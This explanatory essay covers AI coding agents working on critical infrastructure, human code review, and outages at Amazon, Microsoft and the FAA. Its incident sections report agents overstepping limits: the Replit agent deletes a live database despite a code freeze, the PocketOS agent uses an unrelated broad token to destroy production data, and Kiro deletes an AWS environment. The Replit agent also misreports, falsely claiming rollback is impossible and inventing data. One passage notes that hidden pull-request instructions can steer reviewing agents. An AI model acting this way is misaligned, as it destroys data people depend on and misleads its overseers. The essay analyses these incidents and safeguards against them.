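# AI coding agents in critical infrastructure, and the human review that keeps software sustainable

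## How software changes reach critical systems, and what code review is for

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes software over many steps, with little or no human input between them. It runs a large language model in a loop, reading and editing files, running the program and its tests, and checking the errors until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life or disrupt essential services, such as power, water, transport, banking and communications. These systems run on software that their operators continually change.

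Should operators trust agents to make such changes, and must a person still read what an agent writes before it goes live? These questions hardly arose when agents could do little unaided. In March 2025, the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated the measurement in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the result, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, if the answers can be checked, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. Agents already write most of the code inside the leading AI laboratories.

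METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete successfully half the time. Task length is based on how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks have been timed with people attempting them. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. An electricity company would require a success rate far above 50%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more very short tasks. Running an agent again will not fix many of its failures, because it often fails the same tasks every time. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

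The working-week figure is also uncertain because, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in METR's newer set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's original analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more critical, and compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal summarizes the horizons on that work as about 16 and nine minutes at 80% success. The two sets of figures cover different work, so one doesn't refute the other. But a utility's software is probably messy, old and full of rules that only long-serving staff remember, so work on it is probably closer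 to the work inside those companies than to METR's self-contained tasks.

### Reading the code, or not

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He used it for throwaway weekend projects, accepting every change without reading the diffs (the displays of which lines have changed) and pasting error messages back to the model until they went away. Within weeks people were applying the term to any programming with AI. The software engineer Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, defining vibe coding as building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. If somebody has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to another person, Willison considers that software development, even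 if a model wrote the code.

Willison also had a rule against committing code to production, the live system that real users depend on, unless you could explain it to somebody else. By May 2026, Willison had relaxed this rule, admitting in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (Willison, 2026) to no longer reviewing every line, even for production, and to feeling guilty about it. Willison's excuse is that nobody reads every line of a service that another team in the company built, either. But unlike a team, an agent has no reputation to lose, and each unread change that turns out fine makes the engineer more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. This is one person's account, but it carries some weight because Willison had stated the rule publicly and still gradually stopped following it as the agents got better.

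### One change, from first edit to live service

Suppose an electricity company's billing program charges a customer for 51,930 units in a month when the customer used 280. This is an ordinary kind of fault. The company's meters have five digits and return to zero after 99,999, so the program treats any drop in a reading as a rollover and adds 100,000. This customer's reading dropped because an engineer replaced the meter. The old meter went from 48,200 to 48,350 and the new one from 0 to 130, so the program calculated 130 − 48,200 + 100,000 = 51,930.

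The company asks a coding agent to fix the fault, and the agent rewrites the rule. The new code treats a drop in the reading as a meter replacement, looks up the old meter's last reading, and adds the use on the old and new meters (150 + 130 = 280). This is correct for this customer, but it breaks billing for meters that roll over. When a meter rolls over from 99,800 to 80, the company has no replacement on file, so the code uses the opening reading instead, counts no use before the rollover, and bills 80 units where it used to bill 280.

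Next, the change goes through automated tests, small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. The agent writes one for the replaced meter, and it passes. If somebody wrote a test for rollovers years ago, that test now fails, and the agent will probably fix its mistake within minutes. Otherwise, all the tests pass and the mistake stays in. A test catches only what its author thought of, so when one agent writes both the fix and the tests, a wrong idea about dropping readings goes into both. Good tests also used to be a sign that a project was made with care. In half an hour, Willison can now produce a repository with a hundred commits and tests of every line, and can't tell by looking whether it is as good as one made with care.

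The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that has to pass checks before it joins the main codebase. One of these checks is code review, in which someone other than the author examines the change. The reviewer has the old lines, the new lines and an accurate description of the change as a fix for replaced meters. A reviewer new to billing would likely approve it, but one who has worked on billing for ten years would ask what happens when a meter passes 99,999 and rolls over to zero.

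An agent can also review code. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, points out that it can consider the full file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every changed function at once, whereas a person mostly reads the diff. It might well find the rollover rule explained in an old commit. But a reviewing agent built on the same model family as the agent that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes, and an attacker can hide instructions in a pull request that steer the reviewing agent into approving it. Monperrus acknowledges both problems and says that nobody has a complete defence against the attack.

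Next, a maintainer, who is responsible for accepting changes and keeping the software working, merges the pull request, adding its changes to the main codebase. An agent with the right permissions can do this too. Merging catches few problems other than conflicts with other people's edits, but in many teams it is the last point at which a particular person has to approve the change.

A careful company uses a staged rollout, sending the new version to a small share of machines or customers first. This limits the blast radius, meaning how much of the system, and how many people, one faulty change can affect. Suppose a company with a million customers starts with 10,000. It would notice a crash or a batch of absurdly high bills almost immediately, but not the rollover fault. If each household uses 280 units a month and the readings are spread evenly, about 28 of the 10,000 meters pass 99,999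 in any month, and their bills are too low by 140 units on average. This lowers the group's total by about 0.14%. Monitoring, which automatically tracks a live service's errors, speed and output, covers only the quantities somebody chose to measure, and few people complain about a small bill.

The outlook would be worse if the company had installed all its meters in the same year. At 280 units a month, a new meter takes almost thirty years to reach 99,999, so the fault could remain in production harmlessly for decades and then affect most customers within a few years. Engineers call this a latent defect, meaning one that does no harm until particular conditions occur together. Even a very slow rollout would finish too soon to expose it.

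The last safeguard is rollback, a return to the previous version. It can take minutes, and an agent with access to the live system can do it at any hour without human help. Rollback restores the program but doesn't undo bills already sent, though the company can post corrections. When software opens a valve or trips a breaker, the company can't correct the effects in the same way. Billing is therefore only marginally part of critical infrastructure, since wrong bills don't interrupt the power supply unless another program disconnects customers who haven't paid them.

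### What review is for

In the invented case, the outcome depended on a reviewer who happened to know about rollovers. How often does that happen in real reviews? In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird reported on code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people from 16 product teams as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

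Finding defects was the most common main reason for code review, ranked first by 44% of the programmers and 44% of the managers. Yet only 78 of the 570 review comments (14%) concerned a defect. Of those, 65 dealt with small logic errors and five with security. Comments about tidying the code (readability, better practice, unused code) made up 29%, and the next largest group came from people trying to understand the purpose of the change.

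A count of comments is a crude measure. One remark about a security hole can matter as much as fifty about variable names, and some authors presumably fix things beforehand because they know a colleague will look. The interviews offer a better explanation of the gap, which is that reviewers found few deep faults because they did not understand the change well enough. 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more likely to catch something subtle. Finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Bacchelli and Bird warned teams against relying on review for quality assurance, but their evidence also suggests that it works tolerably when the reviewer already knows the code. That condition is harder to meet when agents write the code, because there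 may be no person who knows it as an author does.

Researchers still disagree about how important finding defects is to code review. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) treats it as the core of review, and the shift towards other comments as a drift away from what teams urgently need. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) cites two surveys in which removing functional defects ranked only third among the reasons for review.

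Review also spreads understanding of the system. Only 8% of the Microsoft programmers ranked knowledge transfer first, but every interviewee except one mentioned it unprompted. One manager used reviews to train "backup developers" for parts of the code that only one or two experts knew. The reviewer's question about 99,999 also spreads understanding of the billing service, because afterwards at least one more person knows about rollovers. Monperrus argues that agents can do this better by writing explanations on demand that are fuller than a busy colleague's remarks, and accepts that some informal conversation would be lost. This conclusion seems too hasty for a system that must not stop, because an explanation helps during an outage only if somebody on duty has read it or knows enough to ask for it.

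Review also makes a named person answerable. Some of the Microsoft managers wanted a guarantee that nobody could change the code secretly, which a sign-off provides. An agent cannot fill this role, however good its judgment. It has no licence to lose, and as Monperrus notes, legal and organisational rules assume a human decision-maker, so an automated approval leaves a gap in accountability when a change causes harm. But a signature is the easiest part of review to keep. Someone who approves pull requests all day without reading them remains formally answerable, while the other two jobs of review go undone. That becomes more likely as agents' output exceeds review capacity, the amount of change that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time.

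### Where the disagreement lies

The strictest position is that people must read all the code that goes into critical systems and approve only what they can explain. A more selective one is that people should read the risky part and leave routine changes to tests and agents. Some want people to check specifications (precise statements of what a program must and must not do) and evidence instead of code. Others think human reading is becoming obsolete because agents can review code faster and more cheaply.

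Monperrus argues that human code review is obsolete and criticizes the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person must review it. In Monperrus's account, reviewers approve such code because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval reassures people without much scrutiny behind it, and the queue grows as agents get faster. Monperrus proposes instead that independent agents, possibly built on different models, must agree before code is merged. The criticism of rubber-stamping fits what Bacchelli and Bird found about reviewers who lack context. The case for replacing reviewers with agents is weaker, because Monperrus offers no new experiment and relies on a benchmark of repairs to popular Python libraries and on studies of automated review from 2022 and 2023. None of these tests an agent's review of a power company's code.

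Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code. In a bank or a power grid, those exceptions could cover a large share of the work, and the proposal then comes close to having people read only the risky changes. A person or an agent still has to decide which changes are risky. The billing fix changes a few lines of routine arithmetic, so a filter that sorts changes by size or by folder would let it through unread. Recognizing the risk takes the same knowledge as finding the fault. A specification would not remove the need for that knowledge, because a check against it would catch the error only if its author had remembered rollovers. Otherwise, the code could meet the whole specification and still bill 80 units for 280.

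## Agents with access to live systems: Replit and Amazon

The agent in the billing example could only propose a change, which a reviewer had a chance to stop. Many agents can also act directly on a live system, such as by running a command that deletes a database or restarts a server. Such a command takes effect at once, without a pull request, and a later review of the company's code might not reveal any problem. An operator therefore has to decide what the agent can do without approval, as well as who reviews its code.

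### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit. Users of the service describe a program in ordinary language, and an agent writes and runs it. Lemkin posted about the experiment as it went along, and by the eighth day was complaining of rogue changes, overwritten code and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware, though Lemkin still liked the agent's ideas and its writing.

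Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, which he called a "code and action freeze". On the ninth day he found that it had deleted the application's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Many companies enforce a code freeze through the repository or the release system, which rejects changes until somebody lifts the freeze. Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent kept its access to the database throughout. Language models usually follow such instructions, but an agent runs a great many commands in nine days, and a single lapse was enough to cause the damage.

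The agent then wrongly wrote that a rollback would not work, which would have meant the data were lost. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

The agent's explanation, that it panicked when its queries came back empty, is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback. Its output also said that it had destroyed months of work, although the project was only on its ninth day. A log of its commands would be much more useful. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025)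 lists the faked data alongside the deletion, but in the chronology from Tom's Hardware the faked data came first, so the agent can't have produced it to hide the loss.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this should never be possible. Replit improved its rollback system and began work on a planning mode that would let the agent discuss a project but not change it, which is roughly what Lemkin thought his freeze already did.

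The most important change was to separate development from production. Replit first released this as a beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. An application finds its database through a setting that holds the database's address. According to Replit's current documentation, that setting points to a development copy in the agent's sessions and to the live data in the published application. An agent that runs a deletion command in its session therefore destroys test records, and this protection works whether or not the agent follows instructions. The practice is very old, and Replit's customers could have set up a second database themselves, but people who choose a service so that they don't have to learn such things are unlikely to do so.

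### PocketOS and the misplaced token

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts, so outsiders can compare them.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with its login details. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it then searched unrelated files and found an API token, a long password that lets one program send commands to another. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave full control over everything the company kept at Railway. The agent used it to delete a storage volume with a single request, apparently assuming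 this would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning the rental shops had no record of who was collecting a car or who had paid. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* described how Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup. By April 27 Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

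PocketOS already had the kind of safeguard that Replit added, a separate test environment, and the agent was working in it. But the separation gave little protection because the token worked in both the test environment and the live system. PocketOS had not applied least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires.

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, and complained that customers could not limit Railway's tokens to particular jobs. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could get narrower tokens, down to a single environment of a single project, but conceded that the easiest way to get a token gave it more access than the work needed. So Crane was wrong about what Railway offered, but had a fair point, since a busy customer would end up with a token that was too broad.

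Railway had also designed its protections for people. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. That made some sense when the programs using the API were scripts, which delete only what their authors told them to. An agent can misjudge a situation as a person can, but it uses the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions and to backups, which had vanished from the customer's view along with the volume. It also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster, but Crane waited more than 30 hours for a clear answer on whether Railway could recover anything.

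The agent was under written rules against this sort of behaviour. One of them forbade destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. That rule, read literally, doesn't cover deleting a storage volume. Nobody can list every destructive command in advance, so there is good reason to limit an agent's access as well as instruct it. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis, in which it wrote that it had guessed. But the essential facts don't depend on that diagnosis, because Railway confirmed the token, the request and the missing delay.

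Other deletions in 2026 look similar. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the automation failed to distinguish real systems from ones it could safely delete, and it erased the live site, including years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and admitted that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent both make and carry out the changes. In July several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). That page is an AI-generated summary of press reports and doesn't show how often this happens, but it evidently still happens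 with better models.

### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Small companies and individual engineers made these mistakes, but AWS, which has some of the most experienced operations staff anywhere, reportedly had a similar problem. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro had selected as the best course to "delete and recreate the environment", as GeekWire relayed, meaning the servers, settings and data stores in which a service runs.

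Amazon confirmed the interruption but described it as extremely limited. It affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, located in mainland China. No customer had contacted the company about it. The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it involved AWS "entirely false," and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

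The December incident was tiny by the standards of cloud failures. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and many other services, and that Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software. Ordinary automation had done far more harm than Kiro, but the Kiro incident matters because of how the agent was able to delete anything.

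Suppose a company requires two people to approve every change to production. It usually enforces this in the code repository, which blocks a pull request from merging until someone other than the author approves it. But engineers also need to be able to repair a live system at any hour, so some of them hold a role, a named set of permissions, that lets them send commands straight to the cloud service. When one of these engineers starts an agent, the agent runs under the engineer's login and inherits the role. If the agent sends a command to delete the environment, the cloud service checks that the role permits it and carries it out, just as it would for the engineer. The second approval is never triggered because there is no pull request.

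An agent that asks for permission before deleting something doesn't restore review by a second person, because it asks the engineer who started it. At most one person approves the deletion, and nobody does if the engineer has told the agent to proceed without asking.

It is uncertain how closely this matches events at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the agents had an operator's permissions and that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. The blog post *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) says that an engineer would typically have needed a colleague's approval, but that Kiro's actions did not trigger this requirement. Both accounts are second-hand. But Amazon itself listed "mandatory peer review for production access" among the safeguards it added, so peer review was evidently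 not mandatory for that kind of access before.

### Does "user error" rule out the agent?

Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". It said that the engineer's role was misconfigured and gave broader permissions than expected, that Kiro requests authorization by default, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI was a coincidence.

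If the role was misconfigured, that was a cause of the outage, because AWS would have refused the command under a narrower role. There could still be a second cause, because an excessive permission has no effect until someone uses it. It can go unused for years, like the latent defect in the billing program. Here an agent used it to carry out a plan that it had apparently devised itself. If either the excessive permission or the plan had been absent, Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up.

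Amazon is right that a person could have typed the same command, but an operator needs to know how likely a person or an agent is to do so. A conventional script deletes an environment only if its author wrote that step. An engineer can improvise, but would probably know whether customers were using the environment, and would have to explain 13 hours of downtime to colleagues. An agent also improvises, much faster, and may have no information about the environment beyond what it has read during the task. A permission that was reasonably safe for an engineer to hold may therefore become unsafe once an agent shares it. Amazon was also encouraging such sharing, as Engadget reports that its leadership had set a target for 80% of employees to use Kiro weekly.

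Amazon did not say in its published reply whether Kiro asked for approval before it deleted the environment. If it did ask and the engineer agreed, "user error" is a fair description, although the engineer was approving the agent's plan, possibly in a hurry. If the engineer had let Kiro run unattended, the agent's autonomy was part of the cause. The Financial Times's reporting suggests that Kiro ran unattended. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

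Other reports also describe agents going past limits that people set for them. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. In September, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further unauthorized actions by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's.

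Operators can close the gap in two ways. They can require a second person's approval for access to production itself, as Amazon now does, so that the check applies to commands as well as to code. Or they can give the agent its own role, with permission to read most things, change a few and delete nothing, which is broadly in line with official advice on agents. But operators want agents partly to make repairs overnight, and an agent with so few permissions can't repair much. A compromise is to let the agent take steps that the operator can easily reverse, such as returning to the previous version of a program, and to require approval for anything irreversible from a person who did not start the agent.

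### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon's online store had four serious failures in the first week of March 2026. The longest, on March 5, locked customers out of checkout, prices and account details for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The company's retail technology staff discussed the failures at their weekly meeting the following Tuesday, and two incompatible accounts of what had gone wrong emerged.

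One account comes from internal documents that journalists obtained. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarizes the Financial Times's report on a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and the later one left out the reference to AI. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote that best practices for using generative AI were not yet fully established, according to CNBC.

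Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It said that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that Amazon's systems then allowed the mistake to spread further than it should have. The company added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its own initial claims.

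Amazon's statement and the original note could both be right. The note described a half-year trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, whereas Amazon's statement covers a few outages within about a week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a much broader category than "AI-written code", and would include a change that an engineer typed by hand on an AI tool's advice. Whoever deleted the reference may have been correcting an exaggeration or removing an embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which.

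Further figures come from internal documents that Business Insider saw and NDTV summarized. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Its AI assistant Q was one of the triggers, so this is probably the incident with the wiki. On March 5, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a production change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. If the documents are accurate, the larger loss came from skipping an existing check. That is a strong argument for enforcing approval in the release system, whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

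The wiki incident is also evidence that keeping a person in the loop may not be enough. The AI tool took no action and, according to Amazon, wrote no code. An engineer believed its advice and made the change. A second approver would have helped only if they knew the wiki page was out of date or checked whether it was. The reviewer of the billing fix needed the same kind of knowledge about five-digit meters.

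Journalists and Amazon also disagree about what the company did next. The Financial Times, citing an email by Treadwell, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and a spokesperson repeated the denial in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Some later commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, nevertheless presents extra senior review of AI-assisted changes as something Amazon introduced, although this remains unconfirmed.

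A different measure may explain some of the confusion. According to the documents that NDTV summarized, Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems. Engineers working on them had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. As described, these requirements applied to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so Amazon could have imposed them and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI.

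If Amazon had introduced the senior sign-off, it would have assigned reviews to the right people, since Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers who know the code give deeper feedback, but it would also have taken up their time. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan in March that colleagues relied on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is only one engineer's account, but it describes a shortage of review capacity that a sign-off rule would make worse unless engineers also submitted fewer changes. The reset at least limited the extra effort to 335 systems.

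### What surveys of outages can show

Most companies don't disclose such incidents, so figures on how common they are come largely from surveys, often run by companies with something to sell. In July and August 2026, Undo, which makes debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81% of these leaders said their organization had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

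The article does not identify a separate sponsor, so Undo presumably paid for the survey. Undo benefits if managers worry about debugging, and several of the findings support that worry. The leaders estimated that the average engineer spends 16.9 hours a week debugging and only 9.8 producing code, and 93% said that an AI hallucination had led somebody to misdiagnose a problem. Undo also chose the questions, and an AI vendor would probably have asked different ones, though none of this makes the answers false.

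The 81% is also weak evidence that AI makes software less reliable, because a large company has many incidents and only one has to involve AI for the company to be counted. Suppose a company has 20 production incidents in six months, and AI tools played a part in a tenth of its changes. If those changes fail as often as the others, the chance that at least one of the 20 incidents involves AI is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A survey could therefore find a figure above 80% even if AI had made the software no less reliable. To show that AI-assisted changes are worse, a company would have to compare their failure rate with that of its other changes.

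Self-reports show what managers believe and where they see problems. The leaders in Undo's survey estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it, and 79% said that their release cycles were no faster than before AI. The second answer is more credible because managers know how often their company releases software, while it is much harder for them to judge how well someone else understands a piece of code.

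Respondents could also interpret "linked" differently. One manager might count Amazon's wiki incident because the engineer acted on an AI tool's advice, while another might exclude it because Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI.

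## The United States outages of November 2026

In November 2026, politicians and journalists had to decide for themselves what counted as an outage linked to AI, as the managers in Undo's survey had. Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday, November 12. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. Over the next week, several large banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, also had outages.

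Nobody has published evidence that AI-written code or an AI agent caused any of these failures. AI may have contributed to the bank and NSA outages by finding security flaws faster than people could safely fix them, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence about Microsoft or the FAA.

### Microsoft 365, November 12

The outage started at 16:20 UTC (11:20 a.m. in New York) and lasted until 16:10 UTC on Friday, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of Microsoft's final report. Most users of Exchange Online, the email service, could not open their mailboxes. The outage also disrupted Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the security product Defender.

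Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) of November 20 traced the failure to a latent defect in Windows on its gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on to services such as email. The defect affected only the configuration that Exchange Online used, not ordinary Windows machines. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, cites Microsoft's preliminary report of November 15 that the defect arrived in July in an update built for these gateways. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

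The fault was a kind of lock contention. A program that runs many tasks at once uses locks to stop two of them from changing the same data at the same time. While one task holds a lock, any others that need it wait, and waiting can use processor time and memory. If many tasks need the same lock, the server can spend most of its resources on waiting and stop responding to users. A machine with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them compete for the lock.

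The update passed its load tests, in which engineers send a server heavy artificial traffic, because Microsoft had run them mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. Weaker machines usually make the test stricter because they run out of capacity first, but with this defect the newer, more powerful machines did worse.

Three conditions then coincided. Maintenance had reduced the number of working gateways, Teams traffic had moved onto them, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says the servers would have coped without the defect. A hypothetical example shows why all three conditions were needed. Suppose 100 gateways each carry one unit of traffic at the peak, and the defect freezes any server that carries more than about 1.39 units. Nearly 14% of the real capacity was out of service, and removing 14 servers from the example leaves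 86 carrying 1.16 units each, which is safe. If Teams instead adds 20 units while all 100 servers are working, each carries 1.2 units, also safe. With both changes, 86 servers share 120 units and carry almost 1.4 each, and one of them freezes.

The gateways' automatic rerouting then made things worse. When a server stops responding, the system sends its traffic to the servers still running. This is sensible when a single machine breaks, but here the others had the same defect and were already close to the limit, so each failure pushed another server over it. In the example, once only 20 servers are left, each receives six units. On the day, more than 80% of the real servers stopped responding within two hours, and those that engineers restarted failed again under the backlog of traffic.

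Rollback didn't help much either. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, said the normal tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behavior. Rollback works best when the most recent change caused the failure, but a latent defect can have months of other changes made after it.

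The preliminary and final reports differ on one detail, the cause of the missing 14%. The first attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before, and the second to planned maintenance. Both could be true if something went wrong during the maintenance, and the mechanism is the same either way. The account comes entirely from Microsoft, but it is fairly credible because the company blames its own code and tests. The account involves no AI tool, and whether one helped write the July update is guesswork.

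### The halt to departures, November 13

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude traffic over the United States. The FAA ordered a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off, and described it as a precaution (*Nationwide Ground Stop*). Controllers never lost radar or radio completely, but more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

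Several explanations appeared within a day. On Friday evening officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's old telecommunications network, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that recently installed digital equipment had kept working. Unnamed sources cited in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) said instead that an update to the network had caused a reboot, a crash and then the outage. Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that by Saturday Duffy was pointing to work by L3Harris, the network's maintenance contractor, which had been replacing old equipment at a remote site.

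These accounts mostly fit together. L3Harris was installing a new device at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, presumably the "update" in the CBS report. The FAA found that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds then flooded the network. Modern equipment could easily handle that rate (200 to 250 a second), but parts of the FAA's network date from the 1980s. The new device therefore started a flood that the older equipment couldn't handle. Officials later focused on the flood in their explanations, and only anonymous sources have reported the reboot and crash.

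The companies still disagree about why the flood began. On November 30, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fiber, and said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change. HPE, which owns Juniper, the new router's maker, replied that the device had worked as its installer configured it. HPE also said it does not make the router for which L3Harris wants new software, according to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*. Cisco, which made the old routers, declined to comment.

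FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the fullest explanation on December 1, as reported in the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians had first tried to install the router on October 21 and failed. When they returned on November 13, a flaw in the fiber line again made it hard to configure, and the technician "ultimately forced it through". The messages then spread over a backup copper line and across the network. Bedford said the bad installation had also exposed a design flaw, which nobody had noticed until three elements combined.

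All the parties have something at stake. L3Harris has a contract worth $1.7 billion, and possibly twice that, to upgrade the network. After the stop, Duffy nearly doubled a funding request to $50 billion, which is easier to justify if outdated equipment was at fault. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy was blaming L3Harris by December 2, and the department had asked its inspector general to investigate the company while conceding that the FAA's oversight should have been better. It is well established that the installation triggered the flood, but not how to divide the blame among the installer, the fiber line, the two makers' equipment and the network's design.

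Some people also suspected SMART, an AI system that the FAA had recently introduced to make recommendations to air traffic controllers. Duffy said it could not have played any part, because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to follow aircraft. He may have wanted to defend a new project, but everything investigators have found since also points away from SMART, to Arkansas and to a second device in Amarillo, Texas. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) notes that officials also found no sign of a cyberattack or of a connection with the Microsoft failure.

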